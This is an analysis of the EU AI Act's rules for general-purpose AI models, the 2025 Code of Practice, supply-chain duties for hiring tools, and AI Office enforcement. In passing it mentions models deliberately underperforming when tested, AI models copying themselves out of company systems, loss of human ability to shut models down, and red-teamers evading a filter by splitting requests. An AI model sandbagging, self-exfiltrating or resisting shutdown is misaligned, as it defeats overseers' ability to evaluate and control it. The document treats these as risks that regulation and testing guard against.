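Capability tests address the problem more directly. One example is the combined benchmark score proposed in a collection of outside studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) published. But a regulator can test a model only after its developer has trained it. Scores also depend on how the tester phrases the questions, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests or submit a different version from the one it sells. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, adds that models soon reach the top scores on many benchmarks and that there are no standard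 methods. It therefore supports compute as the main indicator for now, with capabilities as an optional alternative.

The rules would work better if they used both compute and tests, at different times. A developer could notify the Commission based on planned compute, then use tests of the finished model to support a rebuttal. The Commission could also test promising models below the threshold to decide which ones to designate. This would keep the early warning that compute provides, but the AI Office would have to maintain reliable tests and keep replacing them.

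A model like ESM3 would fail every general test of mathematics, programming and science, so regulators who relied on those tests would still miss it. To find hazardous biology models, they would need to test what models can do with proteins or genetic sequences. If the hazardous models were too narrow to count as general-purpose, Parliament and the Council would have to change the Act or regulate them under another law.

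## What must model providers do, and what does the Code of Practice add?

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Both articles are short, so most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53, which EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as amended in July 2026, contains four main duties. A provider must:

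- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have opted out of text and data mining;
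- publish a summary of the content it used for training, following an official template.

The first two duties do not apply to a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights (the model's trained parameters) along with information on its architecture and use. The exception does not cover systemic-risk models.

The Code explains how to carry out the first three duties. Alexander Zacherl, who was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it, reproduces its full text in *Code of Practice* (2025). For documentation, the Code provides a standard form that marks which entries are for the AI Office and which are for companies building on the model. A recruitment agency building a hiring tool could ask for further information it needs, and the provider would normally have to answer within 14 days, although it could withhold trade secrets. Providers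 must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years.

The copyright chapter deals mostly with crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. A signatory's crawlers must not get around paywalls, and they must obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to leave alone. They must also skip sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent, large-scale infringers. The signatory must take technical steps to stop its model from reproducing protected training material unlawfully, and accept complaints from rights holders. Doing all this does not prove that the provider has obeyed copyright law, because the courts decide that.

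The fourth duty, the training summary, is separate from the Code, so a provider that signs the Code must still complete the Commission's template for the summary. The Commission published the final template on 24 July 2025, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### Four short duties for systemic-risk models

Article 55 sets four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

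Companies could not tell from this text whether a week of red-teaming was enough, how much risk could remain at release, or which attackers their security had to withstand. Few standardised protocols for testing dangerous abilities existed when the Act passed. In product-safety law, European standards bodies fill in such details, but they usually take years, and the duties for model providers applied from August 2025. A code could be ready sooner than standards and was easier to revise than a law. It also suited the governments that had demanded self-regulation in November 2023, since companies could help write it.

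Article 56 required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If there was no adequate code by August, the Commission could impose common rules instead. Developers therefore had a good reason to take part, even if they disliked the idea of a code.

### Writing the Code

The AI Office invited participants at the end of July 2024 and received 427 responses to its first consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September, and Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) puts the number of stakeholders consulted at more than 1,400. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Participants commented on each draft, and model providers also met the drafters in separate workshops.

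The first draft of the Code, from 14 November 2024, had 36 pages. The second, five weeks later, had 66 and introduced key performance indicators to measure whether companies kept their commitments. The third, from 11 March 2025, contained 18 commitments, 16 of them for systemic-risk models. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chairs invited written comments until 30 March. The final version has 12 commitments, ten of them for systemic-risk models, and no performance indicators. It came out two months late, which Deloitte attributes to substantive disagreements between stakeholders.

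Much of the reduction from 16 commitments to ten came from merging, but at least one promise became weaker. The third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks. The final text instead requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" in some appropriate way, and lists non-retaliation as one of several examples.

The drafters also changed which risks every company must assess. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research as systemic risks. By the third draft, neither was a separate item on the compulsory list. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested to the Commission in March 2025 that the drafters were making it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, although signatories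 must consider it when they look for further risks.

Companies had pressed for a narrower text. To justify narrowing its coverage of discrimination, they could cite the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. That requirement does less to explain narrower coverage of automated AI research, which depends heavily on advanced capabilities. The Code still treats this automation as a possible source of loss of control, a risk that every signatory must assess.

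### From training to release

The safety and security chapter takes up most of the Code and applies only to systemic-risk models. Suppose a developer that has signed the Code plans a model that will take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that it expects to be very good at programming.

#### The framework

Because the planned computation exceeds the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission before training begins. It must approve a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. The framework describes how the developer will test for systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable, and what protections it will add as its models become more capable. It must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

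The developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it, and must review the framework at least once a year after release. It must also make clear who in the company is responsible for these risks. For example, it can have a senior executive who does not run research or products monitor the risks.

During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it chose in advance. For example, it might run an automated test of hacking skills after every additional 10^25 FLOP. If a score rises unexpectedly, the developer must consider a deeper assessment.

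#### The four risks

Before release comes a full assessment. Every signatory must cover four risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model could make it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons or materials, or make an attack or accident worse.
- *Loss of control*: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them.
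- *Harmful manipulation*: the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how harm might occur. In one cyber scenario, a criminal group without skilled programmers uses the model to find an unknown flaw in the control software of an electricity network.

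The tests must show what likely attackers could get out of the model. Testers must be at least as skilled as those attackers at drawing out its abilities, and must give it similar tools. They also need access, where it exists, to a version with few or no safeguards, because a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to. They must reduce the chance that the model deliberately does badly when it recognises a test. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

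The developer uses these results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be numerical or, according to Zacherl's copy of the Code, a rating such as "moderate".

#### Deciding whether to release

For each of the four risks, the developer must have defined measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current ability, so that there is always a next level to watch for. For cyber offence, our developer might use these three:

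1. The model can exploit publicly known flaws.
2. It can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks.
3. It can break into a well-defended network without human help.

Suppose the model reaches the second tier, where the framework allows release only if safeguards block almost all requests for help with an attack. In the first round of tests, red-teamers get past the filter by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. The developer improves the filter, limits the riskiest functions to customers whose identity it has checked, and tests again. It must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may have missed something and users may find new ways around the filter. It can release the model only if it then judges every systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

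The developer makes that judgement itself, but it must normally have independent outside evaluators test the model too. It is exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still found no qualified evaluator, but it must then treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty.

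The first exception could matter a great deal. A developer that later sells a smaller version of a model can skip the outside evaluation if the new version scores no higher on general and risk-specific benchmarks and the developer foresees no new danger. This saves effort where little has changed. But the developer can also compare the new version with a model released before July 2025, even if nobody ever assessed that model under the Code. The developer must only know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

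#### Security

The developer must also decide which attackers could try to steal the model, and protect it against them. At a minimum, it must plan for insiders and for a non-state group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Insiders include disgruntled employees and AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. The list doesn't name attackers working for a foreign government, but the developer must plan for them if it has reason to expect them. A developer would struggle to argue that no government was interested in a model at the second cyber tier.

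A model needs none of these protections if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable up to a point, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But each new open release can exempt more closed models from the security commitment, including models with one dangerous skill that the open model lacks. The text compares capabilities in general and does not address that case.

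#### The report to the AI Office

The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. It explains why the risks are acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong, gives the results of all relevant evaluations, and describes the safeguards and their limits. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see more than the scores. It also describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

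The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days after that, provided it first supplies a shorter one explaining why it is releasing the model. The public receives a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model. It gives a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The exceptions are when nothing relevant has changed, when the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or when the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

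### Serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act sets no number of days for reports under Article 55. In the Code, the time depends on what the model helped to cause:

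| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The cybersecurity deadline also covers incidents outside the Act's definition. A signatory would have to report that thieves had copied a model's weights even if they had not yet used them and none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) had occurred. This is a sensible addition because authorities can do much more about a stolen model before somebody uses it.

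If the criminal group from the earlier scenario permanently damaged the electricity network, the developer would have two days to report it. The two days start when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the attack. A company could try to avoid the duty by not looking, so signatories must also monitor sources such as police reports, the media and incident databases. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

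### Do public benchmarks cover these risks?

A developer might hope to use the benchmark scores it already publishes to show that its model is safe. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how far such benchmarks cover the abilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They chose five benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, based on the companies' public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions.

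People could not classify so many questions by hand, so the researchers had a language model do it. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three models then labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts. Its score on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The researchers used it to classify the whole set, then decided which abilities and tendencies belonged to each of the Code's four risks:

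| Risk | Questions counted | Coverage | Questions on the most relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on these weapons and materials |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

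The 88.2% figure greatly overstates the coverage of manipulation. Prandi and colleagues included questions about false statements and social bias under this risk, and those make up nearly all of the total. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the set, concern manipulation itself. The totals are also summed across categories, so a question with two labels counts twice. The 844 questions for loss of control are mostly about ethics, and many come from philosophy exams.

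The percentages depend heavily on which questions were included. The largest benchmark, MMLU, contributes 115,700 questions, although developers normally report scores on its test of about 14,000. The larger figure matches the total when nearly 100,000 auxiliary training questions are included. The study also excludes coding benchmarks, as less relevant to safety, and private evaluations. Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models for autonomy and deception. The study is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly developers test their models for these risks.

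But the gaps are large enough that a developer could not satisfy the Code with these benchmarks alone. The drafters did not expect it to, since they also required open-ended testing and listed methods such as red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. The results of such tests are harder to compare between companies than benchmark scores, so an official who receives two Model Reports with different cyber tests may struggle to say which model is more dangerous.

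### What signing does in law

Sources disagree about the legal effect of signing the Code. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write that compliance with the Code gives a provider a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities must assume it has met its duties. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), told its clients that the Code gives no such presumption.

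The Act's wording supports Mishcon de Reya. In EduVerse's copy, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. They give the presumption of conformity only to providers that follow a harmonised standard, and none appears to exist yet for general-purpose models. The Code's statement of objectives also says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. If our developer followed every step but set its cyber tiers far too generously, the Commission could still find that it had broken Article 55.

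Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may take those commitments into account when setting fines. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them, and can expect more requests for information. It would probably have to explain why its methods were as good as the Code's, so the Code is likely to influence even companies that reject it.

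The July 2026 amendment left unclear what counts as an "approved" code. The old Article 56(6), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* prints after the new wording, allowed the Commission to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The amended version in Holistic AI's *Article 56* no longer contains that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result, but those articles still refer to providers that do not follow an "approved" code. A positive assessment, which the Commission gave this Code in August 2025, probably counts as approval, but the Act does not define the word. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these provisions, says in Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important ones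 have more than one reasonable interpretation.

### Who signed and who refused

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and some much smaller firms, but no major Chinese developer.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation, and called the copyright rules an overreach. The Commission accepted the partial signature, but xAI must show by other means that it meets the duties on documentation and copyright. Google signed the whole Code but warned that it could slow AI development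 in Europe and expose trade secrets.

Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, free access for researchers or a report every six months. But it does require evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and recital 114 of the Act mentions independent external testing as one way to do it. A company that finds the Code too demanding can also propose another way to comply. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a provider that refuses to sign has only the 120 words of Article 55 and the Commission's interpretation of them to guide it.

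The burden also depends on how many companies the safety chapter covers. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for that chapter wrote that they had drafted it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They asked the Commission to update the compute threshold or find other ways to keep the group small. Google can probably afford the full process. The cost would be harder to justify for a smaller developer whose model is slightly above 10^25 FLOP and well behind the frontier, even though the Code lets small and medium-sized firms write less detailed reports.

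### Is the Code too loose?

Other critics think developers have too much freedom. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's system of codes and standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, because it leaves discretion to providers and lets industry help set the standards. But they say the Code's measures against misuse are much fuller than the Act's.

The Code requires a developer to define its own risk tiers, justify them and stick to them, but it does not fix the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. One company could follow the Code by refusing to release a model that gives a novice any real help with a biological weapon, while another could follow it by refusing only if the model could guide the novice through the whole process. A company under pressure from a competitor could also revise its framework to allow a release that the old version would have stopped, as long as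 it recorded the change and gave its reasons.

The chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged that they made difficult trade-offs under legal constraints, but called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Their approach has a good practical defence. Nobody in 2025 could have set reliable limits for all four risks, and a wrong number in an official document might have lasted for years. The Code instead ties many duties to the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so the required methods should improve as research does. The AI Office also receives every signatory's framework and can ask a company why its limits are looser than a competitor's.

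That defence would be stronger if the Code required signatories to adopt the strictest limit that several of them had already shown to be workable, which a later version could do. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Two years is a long time when developers release more capable models every few months, so the AI Office would need to issue guidance between reviews.

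## Who answers for what when a model becomes a product?

Articles 53 and 55 cover the model. When another company uses that model to build a product for a high-risk use, the product also falls under the use tiers, and several companies share the work of complying. Article 25 sets most of the rules for dividing that work.

Suppose a software firm licenses a language model from its developer and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. A supermarket chain buys the tool to recruit staff. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft guidelines also cover the hiring of freelancers and other self-employed people.

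| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform the toolmaker, have a copyright policy and publish a training summary (Article 53); assess risks and secure the model if it poses systemic risk (Article 55) | AI Office |
| Toolmaker | Provider of a high-risk system | Meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, carry out the conformity assessment, register the tool, run a quality management system and correct faults (Article 16) | National market surveillance authority |
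| Supermarket chain | Deployer | Follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge, monitor the tool, keep its logs, and tell applicants about it (Article 26) | National market surveillance authority |

The chain has no duties for the model. According to the European Commission, an employer that only gives its staff licences for an existing model is not the model's provider and does not have to check whether the model complies with the Act.

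### What the developer must pass on

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to inform the toolmaker about the model's abilities and limits. Annex XII lists the minimum information the developer must provide, including the uses it accepts and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. For example, the toolmaker might learn that the developer trained the model on public web pages, but not how those pages describe women in engineering. If the developer supplies too little, the toolmaker can complain. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has opened a channel for such complaints.

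Article 25(4) goes further and requires the toolmaker and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the toolmaker needs to comply fully. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added AI models to the list of things a supplier might provide, so the article now clearly covers model developers. It also introduced fines for breaking this rule, with the same maximum as for many other breaches.

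But the Act sets no procedure for companies that can't agree. A start-up that needs one of the few leading models has little leverage over the model's developer. Because the Act requires both companies to reach an agreement, an authority could in principle fine the start-up too.

The developer may also have two supervisors for nearly the same information. The AI Office enforces Article 53, but Article 25 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, so national authorities appear to be responsible for enforcing it in this case.

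These rules don't suit open models well. Article 53 does not require the developer of an open model without systemic risk to inform toolmakers, but Article 25(4) exempts open-source components from its written-agreement requirement only if they are "other than general-purpose AI models". Read literally, Article 25(4) requires a company that publishes a model for anyone to download to have a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk tool on it, including firms it doesn't know about. The toolmaker can at least test the model freely, because it has the weights.

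### Where no company sees the whole

Suppose the tool gives lower scores to applicants from an ethnic minority. The developer knows what data it used to train the model but may not know that anyone is using the model to rank applicants. The toolmaker knows how its instructions turn a CV into a score. Only the supermarket chain sees who applied and whom it hired.

The toolmaker is responsible for the tool's compliance. Article 10 requires it to check the data behind the tool for bias, but it can't see most of the training data. Article 53 does not require the model's developer to look for bias or remove it, and Article 55 probably doesn't either, because such a bias hardly fits the Act's definition of systemic risk. For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 covers only the test data. The toolmaker might argue that this rule applies to its tool, but the argument is weak because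 somebody did train the model. If it fails, the toolmaker has to vouch for data it has never seen. In practice, it can test the tool, adjust the scores or find another supplier.

Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnic origin, which EU data protection law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. The Omnibus extended this permission to model developers and employers, without requiring them to use the data.

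Investigators face the same divisions. A national equality body that suspects discrimination can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model. This route depends on national authorities being ready. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, but 高 reports that only eight had done so by March 2026.

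### If the toolmaker fine-tunes the model

Suppose the toolmaker trains the model further on the chain's past hiring decisions. Training on a set of hiring records takes far too little compute to pass the Commission's one-third limit, so the toolmaker doesn't become the provider of the modified model. But it is still the provider of the tool, and Article 10 now clearly applies to the hiring records. If the chain's recruiters used to favour men, the toolmaker must look for that pattern and correct it.

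If the finished tool favours men, the cause could be the original model, the hiring records or both, and each company can blame the other. The toolmaker could investigate by running the same CVs through the model before and after fine-tuning, but only if the developer still offers the original version.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, trace part of the difficulty to vocabulary. They reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that definitions of "AI system" are common but definitions of "AI model" are scarce. The Act, for example, defines general-purpose models but not models in general. They propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters and architecture, and "system" the model plus everything around it, including the interface. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model,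 while adding a filter changes only the system.

On that definition, nobody has duties under Article 53 for the toolmaker's modified model. The developer documented the original, and the toolmaker changed too little to become a model provider. This matters little for a hiring tool, because the toolmaker must describe the changes in the tool's technical documentation. But if the toolmaker had fine-tuned the model for a product outside the high-risk tier, neither company would have to document the changes.

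Authorities have already had to decide whether a fault lies in the model or in the product. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court held the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, responsible for obscene output because components they had added around the model had elicited it. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have remained in the model. Similarly, a national authority could make a company correct its hiring tool while the bias remained in the underlying model, which the company's competitors also use.

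### If an employer uses a general chatbot

Suppose instead that the chain buys no hiring tool. Its recruiters paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask it to rank them, which the chatbot's terms forbid.

Under Article 25(1), a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The chain has probably changed the chatbot's purpose in this way by using it to rank applicants. It would then have all the duties the toolmaker had, from risk management to the conformity assessment, for software it only rents. But a court might decide that using a product against its terms does not modify its purpose. The European Commission is still preparing guidelines on Article 25.

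If the chain becomes the provider, the chatbot's developer is no longer the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) would normally still require the developer to help the chain. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The developer has no such duty, however, if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The chain would then have all the provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to meet them. The exit clause in the Council's 2022 text would have left a recruitment agency in much the same position.

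This exemption is fair to the developer, which did not choose the use, and the chain can solve its problem by no longer using the chatbot to rank applicants. The exemption is less fair to the applicants, who may never learn that a chatbot ranked them.

The result is different if the developer's marketing contradicts the ban in its terms, because the ban would then not count under the Commission's draft guidelines. The chatbot would have been high-risk from the start, so its developer would have the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, and the chain would be only a deployer. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes them, and notes that many providers mention recruitment in their marketing.

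This approach would revive much of the Council's abandoned plan for general-purpose systems, and a court may reject it. The draft relies partly on whether a high-risk use is "reasonably foreseeable", but Article 3(13), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats foreseeable misuse as outside a system's intended purpose.

### If the developer sells the hiring tool itself

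A developer that builds and sells a hiring tool based on its own general-purpose model is the provider of both. It has the duties in Articles 53 and 16, but it doesn't depend on another company for information. If the tool turns out to be biased, the developer can examine the training data and retrain the model.

The tool also has a different supervisor. The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, even if the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. Digital Policy Alert dates this change to 2 August 2026. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, such as AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, but hiring is not among them.

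The supermarket chain stays under national supervision because it doesn't belong to the developer's group. If a rejected applicant complains, the AI Office is responsible for examining how the developer built the tool, and the national authority for examining how the chain used it. A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the law can send the AI Office a request with its reasons, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

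When a developer builds a hiring tool on its own model, one authority can now examine both together, which should make faults easier to trace. But the information gap remains for independent toolmakers, and two almost identical tools may have different supervisors, depending on whether the toolmaker owns the model or licenses it.

### The timetable

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties for listed uses would have begun on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers. The Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed those duties.

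| Date | Rules for models | Rules for uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | | First eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 apply to new models | |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce them and impose fines | Transparency duties apply; original date for high-risk duties for listed uses |
| 2 December 2026 | | Ban on "nudification" apps and similar systems applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Models from before August 2025 must comply | Original date for high-risk duties for AI in products |
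| 2 December 2027 | | High-risk duties apply to listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | | High-risk duties apply to AI in products |

Lawmakers added the model rules late, but these became enforceable 16 months before the first of the high-risk rules around which the Commission had designed the Act. A toolmaker can already ask for information about a model under Article 53, but it has no high-risk duties to use that information for until December 2027. It also can't yet insist on a written agreement, because the Omnibus postponed Article 25 along with the other high-risk duties. Until then, applicants have to rely on existing laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

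The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, and the Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The rules for general-purpose models did not depend on either, because the Commission supervises those models itself and the Code of Practice was already in place.

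The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once the standards were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. Under the final text, the duties start when those periods end. Companies now know the date, but they will have to comply even if the standards are still missing.

Some hiring tools will remain outside the high-risk rules even then. A tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, or by August 2030 if it is intended for public authorities. The toolmaker can keep selling new copies of an unchanged tool. But if the model's developer replaces the model behind it with a newer version, the tool may rank applicants differently even though the toolmaker has not changed its own software. The Omnibus does not specify whether this counts as a significant design change. It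 should count, since the model does the ranking, but the toolmaker may not know about the replacement unless the developer tells it.

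## How does the AI Office enforce the model rules?

The Commission could not fine developers for ignoring Articles 53 and 55 during the first year those articles applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from model providers, test their models, order them to change or withdraw a model, and impose fines. By early December it appeared to have used only its power to demand information, in a round of requests in late August.

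### Why the Commission supervises models

National market surveillance authorities enforce most EU product-safety law, and under the AI Act they also enforce the rules for most high-risk systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the division of work between member states and the Commission a hybrid model. The Commission has exclusive powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and must entrust that work to its AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*).

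Lawmakers chose EU-level enforcement to make the best use of centralised expertise, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162* page. This makes sense because a developer usually sells the same model in all 27 member states. If each state enforced the rules itself, 27 authorities would have to examine the same training run, and each would need engineers who can test a frontier model. They might also reach different conclusions. National supervision has since started slowly, which strengthens the case for central enforcement.

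The disadvantage is that nobody else can step in if the AI Office is slow or short of staff. A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers when its own work requires it, such as an investigation into a biased hiring tool, but it cannot itself enforce these rules against the model's developer.

Other people can also prompt the AI Office to act. Companies that build on a model can complain if they think its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). 高 also describes a complaint tool for the public and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute thinks such outside pressure may be important, because the Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice.

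### The year without penalties

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of new models had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. The AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assessed and reduced risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A provider could decline to answer without risking a fine.

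The Commission used the year to prepare an implementing regulation that governs evaluations and proceedings. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026. The Commission adopted the final version on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect.

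Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation specifies whether the Commission can fine a provider for a breach that began and ended during that first year. The Commission has a much clearer basis for fining a provider for a breach that continued past 2 August 2026, such as a missing training summary.

Providers of older models have longer to comply, until August 2027. This later deadline could apply to all 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above the compute threshold by mid-2025, if their providers had already released them in the EU. For another eight months, then, a provider may be able to answer a question about an older model by saying that the duties do not apply to it yet.

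### Asking for information

The AI Office still prefers to start with compliance dialogues, which it calls its "first tool of choice". It expected to hold more of them after August 2026.

If talking to a provider is not enough, the Commission can send it a formal request under Article 91. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It can also ask on behalf of its scientific panel. The request must give the legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted and set a deadline. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

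The developer in the earlier cyber example has a model that can find unknown flaws in software. In its Model Report, the developer claims that a filter blocks almost all requests for help with an attack, and includes five sample conversations from each evaluation. If officials doubt the claim, they can ask for the full test records.

The Commission can fine a company for giving a false or incomplete answer, or for refusing to answer. In practice, it would send a second request before fining a company for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

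### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on documents, which can only show what the developer tested. It does so after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a risk at EU level, without having to show that the provider's information was insufficient.

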